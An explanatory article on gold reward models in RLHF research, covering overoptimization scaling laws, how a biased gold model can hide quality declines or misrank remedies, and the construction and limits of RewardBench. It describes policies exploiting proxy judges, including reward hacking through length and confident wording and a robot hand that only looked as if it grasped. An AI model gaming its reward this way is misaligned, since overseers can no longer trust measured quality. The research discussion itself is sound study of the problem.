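# Do gold reward models represent human preferences or the biases of their training data?

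## What is a gold reward model, and why is one used in place of people?

Companies that build chatbots usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their picks. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number estimating how much people would prefer that response. The company then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

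A gold reward model stands in for human judges in experiments on training language models with reward models. Finding out where this training goes wrong would require human judgments of enormous numbers of responses, so researchers instead choose one reward model, usually a large one, and treat its scores as the true preferences. They train smaller reward models on its labels, train language models against the smaller ones, and use the gold scores to judge whether the language models got better or worse. How closely these scores match human judgments depends first on how a reward model learns to score responses.

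### From pairs of responses to a score

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and the reward model that later became the best-known gold model. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and a collection of such pairs is called preference data. OpenAI took a language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and replaced its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into words, with one that outputs a single number.

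Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If response A has the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that people prefer A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The formula turns the difference of 1 into a probability of 0.73 that people prefer A. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response people chose. If the contractor picked A, the loss is 0.31, and training pushes the two scores slightly further apart, in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model gave to B. If the contractor picked B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores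 closer together, in proportion to 0.73. Surprising labels therefore move the scores more than expected ones, and over many thousands of pairs the scores settle where the pushes balance.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score would change no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and researchers set it by convention. The formula also doesn't record why a response won. If contractors picked longer answers more often, a model would lower its loss by giving points for length, whether or not the contractors chose those answers for their length.

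### Optimising against the score

The policy is the language model whose responses we want to improve. The simplest way to improve them is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt from the policy, scores them all with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. The improvement comes entirely from selection, and the policy's parameters don't change.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Most set-ups subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, so that the policy earns

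$$r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_0$ is the policy it started as, and $\lambda$ sets how much drift costs.

The average of that logarithm, over responses that the current policy writes, is the KL divergence between the two policies. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that it would once have written rarely. Researchers use it as a gauge of how much optimisation has taken place. For best-of-n they usually skip the measurement and compute

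$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression is an upper bound and can be badly off. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs. However large n becomes, the true divergence never passes 0.69, while the formula climbs without end. It is nearly exact when the same response hardly ever turns up twice among the n draws. At n = 60,000 that requires every single response to have a probability far below one in 3.6 billion, which is an easy condition for a paragraph of free text and a hard one for a yes-or-no answer.

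The reward model makes mistakes because it was trained on limited data, and both methods optimize for high scores whether or not those scores are accurate. With enough optimization, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization.

### Why a model took the place of people

By 2022, researchers had often seen overoptimization, sometimes with human raters, but nobody had carefully measured how it grows. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) attribute this to the expense of human labels. The effects are small, so each measurement takes many comparisons, and fitting a curve takes many measurements.

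If an optimised policy wins 52% of comparisons against its starting point, it takes about 2,500 human comparisons to distinguish that result from a coin toss with a margin of two standard errors. Those comparisons give only one point on one curve. Gao and colleagues wanted whole curves for many reward model sizes, many dataset sizes, two policy sizes and two optimisation methods.

A gold model makes this affordable, partly because its scores can be reused. Researchers score one large pool of responses once, then calculate the gold score best-of-n would have reached at every n up to the size of the pool, for any reward model they want to test. For *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues generated and scored 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. These 12.5 million responses, more than any team of contractors could have read, took roughly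 700 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

### The 2022 set-up, step by step

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on demonstrations that people had written for InstructGPT. This produced the initial policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments. The policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the 6B reward model from InstructGPT, which served as the gold model, scored both. The researchers labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred, even if the two scores nearly tied. (They also tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, and got noisier results.) They made 100,000 labelled pairs this way and held back a tenth for validation.

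The researchers trained proxy reward models on the remaining 90,000 pairs. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the largest was half the size of the gold model. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model as well. They used the gold scores only to track how "true" quality changed as the KL divergence grew, not to optimise the policy.

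The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose with it at first, flattened out and then came down. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and the initial policy's gold score set to zero, two short formulas fit the gold curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ is how much gold reward each unit of distance would add if $\beta$ were zero, and $\beta$ sets how fast that gain per unit shrinks as the policy moves away from its starting point. Each optimisation method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. For example, with made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, gold reward under best-of-n would peak at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25,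 which corresponds to drawing about 1,400 responses. The gain would fall to zero at $d = 5$.

The researchers found these shapes by trying out formulas on their data. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very near the start, where its slope is infinite. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the results of a later experiment up to n = 60,000 matched it.

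Gao and colleagues also interpret the coefficients. If a proxy's score equals the gold score plus random noise, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to how much each varies. If the two vary equally, every point of proxy gain brings half a point of gold gain. This loss shows up as an $\alpha$ smaller than the slope of the proxy score. It can never make the gold score fall, so the downturn needs another cause. Gao and colleagues think it comes mostly from responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of the answers it saw, and keep rewarding length far beyond the point where length helps. On this interpretation, $\beta$ measures how badly a proxy breaks down on responses unlike its training data, and it shrank smoothly as proxies got bigger.

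Some of the other results surprised the researchers. A 6B policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2B policy, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing the two methods.

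These results come from GPT-3 models, which are several generations old, so the specific coefficients are out of date, but the experimental set-up is still in use. Gao and colleagues had found no equally clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, where they reran the experiment with a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward a proxy can deliver grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The fit is close, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 on noise-free labels, although a plain logarithm does almost as well for the smallest proxy. This growth is very slow, since five hundred times as much data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. Their theory also implies that increasing KL divergence much beyond the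 logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons can bring no further gain. The proof assumes that gold scores behave like independent draws from a bell curve, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Three gaps, one of them measured

A proxy's score can differ from what people want for three reasons. The proxy may not reproduce the gold model's scores (the proxy-to-gold gap), the gold model may not reproduce the human labels it was trained on (the gold-to-label gap), and the labels may not reflect what people want (the label-to-intent gap). The 2022 set-up measures the proxy-to-gold gap very precisely, but it cannot detect the other two because it treats the gold score as the truth.

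The InstructGPT data allow a rough estimate of the gap between a gold reward model and human labels. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors from the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Two contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. If that agreement rate holds for the test pairs, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match one contractor's label between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on whether disagreement is concentrated on pure toss-ups (73%) or spread evenly over all pairs (84%). The published figures therefore don't show whether the reward models were close to the best possible accuracy or more than ten points below it.

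Static accuracy is the share of pairs in a fixed set for which a model picks the labelled winner. A gold model has the harder task of judging responses from a heavily optimised policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) draw this distinction in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* for their own gold model, which agrees with 79% of held-out labels on pairs of stories written by people. They note that this does not establish agreement with people on stories written by an optimised policy. They call the model a learned anchor and do not treat it as a measure of human writing quality.

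Some studies add noise to the gold labels to make them resemble human ones. Coste and colleagues flip a quarter of the labels at random in part of their experiments, because human annotators disagree at about that rate. In some runs, Aouad and colleagues draw labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changes about a third of the labels, mostly on close calls. In both cases the errors average out with enough pairs, and the proxy recovers the gold model's ordering, including any bias in it. This noise makes the proxy's task harder but doesn't change the gap between the gold model and human labels.

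The gap between labels and what people actually want is older than gold models, and InstructGPT has several examples. The contractors had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have guessed wrong. The contractors were also told to reward epistemic humility, and the researchers suspect that this is why the finished model hedges on questions with a plain answer. Finally, the training labels put helpfulness to the user first, while the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first because those were what the team really cared about. A reward model that reproduced the training labels perfectly would still have put helpfulness first.

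Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their work, and note that labellers may choose a response that only appears to match their intent. The standard example comes from an earlier experiment, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The policies in their own study were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they say the laws they found may not hold once policies can. They tested only two policy sizes and one main environment, though the curves from a second environment, WebGPT, looked similar.

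Gao and colleagues warn that results from the synthetic setting might not carry over to the real world, because reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. The gold model and all the proxies were GPT-3 models with a new output layer. If they misjudge the same responses in the same direction, the proxy's scores agree with the gold model's and the mistake goes undetected. People do not share GPT-3's pretraining, so comparing the proxy with human judgments would have revealed the same mistake. Gao and colleagues do not test for these shared errors.

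### What later studies used as gold

OpenAI's 6B model was not public, so each group that adopted the set-up had to choose its own gold model. Coste and colleagues chose a 7B reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public research kit for learning from human feedback. They considered it reasonable because it was about the same size as OpenAI's and far larger than any of their proxies. They explain that the gold model should be too complex for the proxies to capture, just as real human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

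That is a good reason to expect a realistic proxy-to-gold gap, but it isn't evidence that the gold model agrees with people. Later work tends to conflate the two. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used the same 7B model and wrote that the difference in parameter count justifies using it as a proxy for human labellers. A large model can be hard to imitate because it has learned fine distinctions that people make, or because it has learned many quirks.

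Once public leaderboards existed, benchmark rank became a reason for choosing a particular gold model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) chose Skywork-Reward, an 8B model, for their smaller policies and described it as one of the top performers on RewardBench, which ranks reward models by static accuracy. The model was trained on 80,000 preference pairs and ranked first when it was released, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Ono and colleagues used it to label the training pairs, select the settings for every method under comparison, and then rank the methods.

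Others don't use a reward model in the strict sense. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use an LLM judge as gold, which is a general language model prompted to grade responses against a list of criteria. It costs twenty times as much as the judge they train against, so they use it only for periodic checks, and they state that it is not ground truth. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, describe their gold model as a human-preference model and name the dataset it was trained on, but don't comment on the choice.

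| Study | Year | Gold model | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 2023 | 7B AlpacaFarm reward model | Size: close to the 2022 gold model, far above proxies of at most 1.3B |
| Wolf and colleagues | 2025 | The same 7B AlpacaFarm model | Size relative to the proxies |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | 7B model trained on the Unified-Feedback dataset | None stated |
| Ono and colleagues | 2026 | Skywork-Reward 8B; GPT-4.1 Nano for larger policies | Benchmark rank, for the Skywork model |
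| Yang and colleagues | 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as LLM judge | Stronger than the training judge and from another model family |
| Aouad and colleagues | 2026 | Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Size, implicitly: they present it as a large model |
| Raychev and colleagues | 2026 | Their own 32B model, trained on Reddit votes | A fixed reference they could query at will |

A high rank on a benchmark is relevant evidence because the benchmark compares the reward model with labels the model did not produce. How well it measures agreement with people depends on where those labels came from, and on whether the model remains accurate once a policy starts optimising against it, not just on a fixed set of pairs.

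## What goes wrong in an experiment if the gold model is biased?

A biased gold model arguably causes no problems inside the experiment. Gao and colleagues define the ground truth as whatever their gold model outputs, so the gold model cannot be wrong within their set-up. A finding such as "gold reward peaked at this KL divergence" is true whatever the gold model rewards. On this view, the experiment needs only a target that the proxies cannot copy perfectly, and a large model that rewarded the wrong things would work just as well.

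The defence is sound, but it relies on defining the better answer as the one with the higher gold score. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. From 30,000 responses, it picked an explanation that a pothole lets water in and damages passing vehicles, which got 0.55. By that definition, the extra optimisation improved the answer, but most people would say it made the answer worse. One riddle proves little, since gold scores follow a clean trend only when averaged over many questions, but averaging would not remove a bias that affects many questions in the same direction.

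How much the gold model's bias matters depends on what the researchers conclude. Conclusions about the shape of the overoptimization curve require little agreement between the gold model and people. To rank remedies for overoptimization, researchers need a gold model whose bias doesn't favour one remedy over another. To claim that people would find the optimised responses better, they need a gold model that agrees with people about those responses in particular.

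### The shape of the curve

The early rise of the gold score has little to do with what the gold model rewards. Aouad and colleagues derive it from a bare selection problem. Each possible response has a gold score that comes independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the starting policy chooses among responses without regard to their scores. If an optimised policy stays within a KL divergence of $K$, its average gain in gold score is at most

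$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive number $t$. The bound is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This fits the early part of the measured curves, where gold reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The only property of the gold model in the formula is $\sigma$, the spread of its scores. A model that scored responses by how often they mention the sea would obey the same limit, provided its scores met the same assumptions.

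This limit doesn't explain the later fall in the gold score, because the limit itself never falls. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8B Llama model on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each one. They used each model in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell, even when best-of-n chose among more than a thousand responses. When the gold model was trained with 15% of the labels flipped, the gold score fell noticeably with nearly every proxy.

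The policy, the prompts and the pool of reward models were the same both times. With the first gold model, a researcher would have concluded that overoptimization is barely a problem, and with the other, that it is common. So the early rise is a fairly safe finding with any gold model, while the fall and the point where it begins may be specific to the model chosen. This matters to anyone who uses such a curve to decide when to stop training, because that decision depends on where the peak is.

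### A shortfall of 10% that is really 30%

Some simple algebra shows how much a biased gold model can hide. Let $h$ be how much people would prefer a response, $b$ the gold model's bias and $e$ the proxy's error in copying the gold model. The gold score $g$ and the proxy score $p$ are then

$$g = h + b \qquad\qquad p = g + e = h + b + e$$

Suppose that $h$, $b$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, and that their variances are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The proxy score then has a variance of 1. For normal variables, the average of $h$ among responses with a proxy score of $c$ is $c$ times the covariance of $h$ and $p$, divided by the variance of $p$. Because the three parts are independent, that covariance is just the variance of $h$. The same reasoning applies to the gold score, so

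$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid p = c] = \frac{0.7 + 0.2}{1}\,c = 0.9c \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[h \mid p = c] = \frac{0.7}{1}\,c = 0.7c$$

Gao and colleagues prove the rule for a proxy and a gold model, and here it also applies to the step from the gold model to people. If best-of-n picks a response with a proxy score of 3, its gold score will average 2.7 and its value to people will average 2.1. The researcher measures a shortfall of 10% when the true shortfall is 30%.

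No measurement inside the experiment can reveal the difference. The proxy and gold scores depend on $h$ and $b$ only through their sum, so the researcher would collect the same data if the gold model had no bias at all, or if bias accounted for nearly all of its variance. Better proxies don't help much either. If more training data cut the variance of $e$ from 0.1 to 0.01, the measured shortfall would drop to about 1%, but the true shortfall would still be 23%.

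A bias of this size need not look alarming on a benchmark. Wen and colleagues worked out how the accuracy of a noisy score on pairs of responses relates to its shortfall, under the same assumptions of independence and normality. Applied to the gold model and people, their relation reduces to

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}}$$

which gives 84% for the variances above. A gold model that puts 84% of pairs in the order people would choose can therefore overstate the gain to people by more than a quarter (2.7 against 2.1).

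The exact percentages change if bias and preference are correlated, but with normally distributed scores the selected responses still get better for people as long as the bias varies less than the preference does. The assumption that scores are normally distributed matters more. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers a measure that equals a goal plus some discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal weakens very slowly as one maximises the measure, but it can turn negative if the discrepancy follows a power law, which makes extreme values much more common. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the goal and discrepancy are independent. They find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when extreme values are rare in both,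 but they give an example with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which overoptimization occurs.

### How a bias can hide a decline

With independent normal scores, the responses never get worse for people, only less good than they look. Real biases often depend on a particular feature of the response, such as its length, and then they can hide an actual decline. Suppose people like some extra detail but tire of it, so that an answer with $x$ hundred extra words is worth $4x - x^2$ to them, and the gold model adds two undeserved points for every hundred words. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

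| Extra words | Value to people | Bias | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 200 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 300 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 400 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Up to 200 extra words, the gold model's bias and people's preferences both favor longer answers. Between 200 and 300, the gold score keeps rising while people get worse answers, so a researcher who ended the experiment at 300 would report no overoptimization. By 400, people have lost the whole gain, but the gold score is only one point below its peak. A researcher who stopped there would report a slight decline that began about 100 words later than the real one.

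Testing the gold model on ordinary responses wouldn't reveal this bias. If the answers in the test pairs have at most 200 extra words, people always prefer the longer one and the gold model always scores it higher, so agreement is perfect. Their rankings differ only on answers that an optimised policy writes. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers where people would prefer a short one, but that was in other experiments in the InstructGPT setting and doesn't show that their gold model had a length bias.

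### Which remedy comes out on top

Much of the work with gold models compares remedies for overoptimization. Researchers optimize a policy with each remedy and see which one ends with the highest gold score. A bias in the gold model doesn't affect this comparison if it adds the same amount to every score, but it distorts the comparison if a remedy changes how much of the bias the policy learns, as some remedies are designed to do.

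The variances from the earlier example show how severe this problem can be. Suppose one remedy removes the proxy's copying error $e$, and another removes the bias $b$ that the proxy inherited from the gold model. In each case, best-of-n selects a response that scores three of the proxy's own standard deviations above its average, which takes roughly 450 draws.

| Proxy | Gold score | Value to people |
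|---|---|---|
| Unchanged ($h + b + e$) | 2.70 | 2.10 |
| Copying error removed ($h + b$) | 2.85 | 2.21 |
| Bias removed ($h + e$) | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Removing the bias helps people most, but it gets the lowest gold score of the three. A researcher relying on that score would conclude that it was worse than doing nothing. Ono and colleagues also use gold scores to choose the settings of each method they compare, which in this example would tune every method towards the bias. Removing the copying error, by contrast, improves both columns. Gold scores are therefore more trustworthy for comparing, for example, two amounts of training data than for comparing a proxy that rewards length with one that doesn't.

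A remedy can also replace one bias with another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3B Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted points for length. At the highest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favor confident wording.

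The researchers could see the damage because trivia questions have right answers. For questions without right answers, they would have needed a gold model, and one that also rewards confident wording might have scored the damage as an improvement.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove, more generally, that scores on a fixed set of responses before and after a remedy can be identical whether the remedy worked, shifted the policy to exploiting another feature, or lowered quality. This holds even if the researcher knows the true quality of every response in the set, because the outcome depends on the responses that the optimised policy goes on to write. Experiments with gold models score those responses, which is an advantage over fixed benchmarks. But the proof that such a check is sufficient requires the responses' true quality, which a biased gold model doesn't supply, along with a list of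 other features to track. Of 30 published works on remedies that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, none reported enough evidence to certify success. Twelve measured a gain on the optimised policy's own responses but didn't track the other features that might have changed.

### Stories judged by a model of Reddit votes

Claims about quality as people see it depend most on the gold model being accurate. Almost every result in Raychev and colleagues' October 2026 study of creative writing depends on a gold model, and they are unusually open about what they cannot conclude because of this.

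Their gold model learned from Reddit votes. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) had collected pairs of stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt, and counted the story with more upvotes as preferred. They dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with similar totals. They also kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later, so that extra time to collect votes couldn't explain the win. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A reward model they trained without this last step strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

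Raychev and colleagues trained a 32B Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs, and its predictions matched 79% of held-out votes. If the votes recorded people's preferences perfectly, then by the formula above, bias would account for about 38% of the variance in gold scores. This estimate is rough because noise in the votes lowers the agreement and removing close pairs raises it.

The gold model then relabelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers used its labels to train proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The judges compare two stories instead of giving each a score. Answer-only judges give a verdict immediately and learned by imitating the gold model's verdicts. Thinking judges write out their reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the gold model's verdict.

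The researchers then used the judges to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the judge picked one. The training algorithm, online direct preference optimization (online DPO), made the policy more likely to write the chosen story and less likely to write the other. Every ten steps, the researchers saved some of the policy's stories. The gold model compared the saved stories, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

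On the fixed test, thinking judges matched the gold labels more often than answer-only judges at every size. But in the training runs, answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters. Across all eight settings, the answer-only policies led by an average of 126 points. At that gap, the gold model would pick the answer-only policy's story about two times in three. In five of the eight settings, the gap was larger than the researchers would expect from resampling the comparisons.

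The same thing happened between checkpoints of a single judge. Over 300 training steps, a 4B thinking judge's agreement with the gold labels rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The step-250 checkpoint agreed only 79.2% of the time, but training with it produced a better policy than training with the final checkpoint.

Accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong but not which pairs it gets wrong, which may explain both results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that errors in a reward can hold back a policy's progress, make almost no difference or even help, depending on the policy's starting point and how it learns. Raychev and colleagues similarly point out that in online DPO, two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions if they err on different pairs. The researchers didn't collect the data that would show whether this caused the reversal.

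Some of the findings would hold even if the gold model's ratings of stories matched people's preferences very poorly. In one run, between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own thinking judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two scales aren't comparable, but the opposite directions show that the policy was exploiting differences between the judge and the gold model.

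The ranking of the two kinds of judge is less secure because the gold model is itself an answer-only judge and belongs to the same Qwen3 family as every proxy and policy in the study. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that fine-tuned judges revert to the preferences of their original models on stories unlike their training data. If the gold model and the answer-only proxies revert to similar preferences, part of the answer-only advantage would come from that similarity rather than better writing. They suggest comparing the gold model with the 32B model it came from, using the same pairs of human stories and of stories from early and late in training. They did not run this test, and they note that agreement between the two models still wouldn't show which stories people prefer.

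The claim that the answer-only policies write better stories is even harder to support. In the setting with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy's highest-rated point opened with the same line. The gold model compares two stories for one prompt at a time, so its ratings cannot account for this repetition across prompts. A person who read ten of the stories would notice it at once. Raychev and colleagues therefore describe the answer-only advantage as a result about optimising preferences and not about diversity.

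They also had a second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compare stories from the highest-rated points of the two kinds of training. It chose the answer-only story in 42 of 80 comparisons, or about half (95% interval 42% to 63%). The answer-only policy won 17 of 40 comparisons with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges. If the gold ratings were accurate, it would have won about 27 and 33. Some of that difference probably arises because the researchers chose which points to compare by their gold ratings, and ratings chosen for being high tend to be too high. Raychev and colleagues call the check inconclusive. The second judge came from the same model family, followed different instructions and was shown each pair in only one order.

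They also list other limitations. The two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as in whether they reason, so the study can't show that reasoning caused the reversal. Each curve comes from a single training run. The tests of the gold model, the proxies and the policies all reuse the same 1,000 pairs or their prompts, so they aren't independent. The main experiments cover only creative writing, and no person judged any of the policies' stories.

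The closest human evidence comes from Fein and colleagues, who tested a smaller reward model trained on the same kind of votes. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote stories for 40 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers compared them. The workers generally agreed with the reward model. This suggests that a model trained on Reddit votes can recognise good machine-written stories, at least when the difference in quality is as large as that between the best and the worst. Distinguishing between the outputs of two heavily optimised policies is harder, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o hadn't been trained against the reward model.

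## Does a high benchmark score show that a reward model tracks human preferences?

Checking a reward model's leaderboard score is faster and less expensive than testing the model on crowd workers, as Fein and colleagues did. A high score is good evidence that the model can tell a correct or safe response from a flawed one, but much weaker evidence that it can tell which of two acceptable responses people would prefer. RewardBench, the leaderboard most often used to choose gold models, contains few comparisons between acceptable responses.

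### How RewardBench builds its pairs

The Allen Institute for AI released RewardBench in 2024 as the first benchmark for reward models. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe its construction in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. The benchmark measures static accuracy, so random guessing earns 50%. Its 2,985 pairs fall into four sections:

| Section | Pairs | What makes a response the winner |
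|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | It comes from a stronger chatbot (GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B, for example), or an LLM judge rated it much higher |
| Chat Hard | 456 | It follows the prompt, while the other often answers a slightly different one; some pairs use close ratings from an LLM judge |
| Safety | 740 | It refuses a harmful request or, for 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, it answers |
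| Reasoning | 1,431 | It is working code against buggy code (984 pairs), or a human-written maths solution against a wrong one from a model (447 pairs) |

The researchers wanted pairs in which one response is worse for a reason anyone can verify, such as a bug or a false statement. They checked the pairs by hand and tried to make the winning responses no longer than the losing ones, so that a model could not score well just by rewarding length.

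A fifth section, Prior Sets, holds about 17,000 pairs from four older preference datasets and is the main place where human preferences enter. Lambert and colleagues gave it half the weight of the other sections because its labels are noisy and its tasks poorly defined. The leading open model of the time, ArmoRM, therefore got a total of

$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = 89.0$$

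Prior Sets, the fifth section, accounts for one ninth of this total. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later left it out, describing RewardBench as four sections with 2,985 pairs.

The 2024 results already suggested that the constructed pairs and the human labels measure different things. The top seven open reward models had total scores from 78.7 to 89.0, but they all scored between 71.4 and 75.3 on Prior Sets, where the sixth-ranked model did best of the seven. The eighth-ranked model, StableLM 2 12B Chat, had a total score of 77.4 but scored 48.4 on Prior Sets, slightly worse than guessing. It is a chatbot trained by DPO without a separate reward model, so its reward for a response comes from how much more likely training made that response. DPO models generally did poorly on Prior Sets.

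Part of this pattern may come from the older datasets. Annotators disagreed so often that accuracy on some of these datasets peaks between 60% and 70%, which could explain why the best models have similar scores. Some reward models had also trained on other pairs from the same datasets, which gave them an advantage. Neither explanation accounts for why a model that ranks eighth overall does no better than chance on human labels.

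Lambert and colleagues listed the lack of human preference data as the first limitation of their benchmark. They also warned that formatting in the Reasoning section might reveal the correct answer, and that some models may have been trained on the chat prompts. They did not yet know whether a high-scoring reward model gives good results when used to train a policy, and called finding out a crucial next step.

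The benchmark is nevertheless good at exposing specific faults. Starling-RM-34B, fifth among open models, picked the right response in 91% of ordinary instruction-following pairs, but in only 31% of pairs where the losing response was a good answer to a closely related prompt. UltraRM-13b preferred a refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests. These faults matter to anyone considering either model as a gold reward model, and an average over human votes could easily hide them.

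### Why top scores became less informative

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who built the *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset at NVIDIA, argue that RewardBench is no longer relevant for comparing the best reward models, partly because their scores exceed 95%. If all pairs counted equally, a model scoring 95% would get about 150 wrong, and gaining one percentage point would mean getting 30 more right. A few dozen wrong or predictable labels can therefore change the ranking.

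Some of the labels can be predicted from surface features. In the maths pairs, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one puts it after the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could learn to prefer boxes without checking any mathematics. The solutions also differ in length. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human-written ones average 219 tokens, because they skip steps that people do in their heads, while step-by-step solutions from models average 407. In the chat pairs, the two responses usually come from different models, so a reward model can succeed by recognising the stronger model's style.

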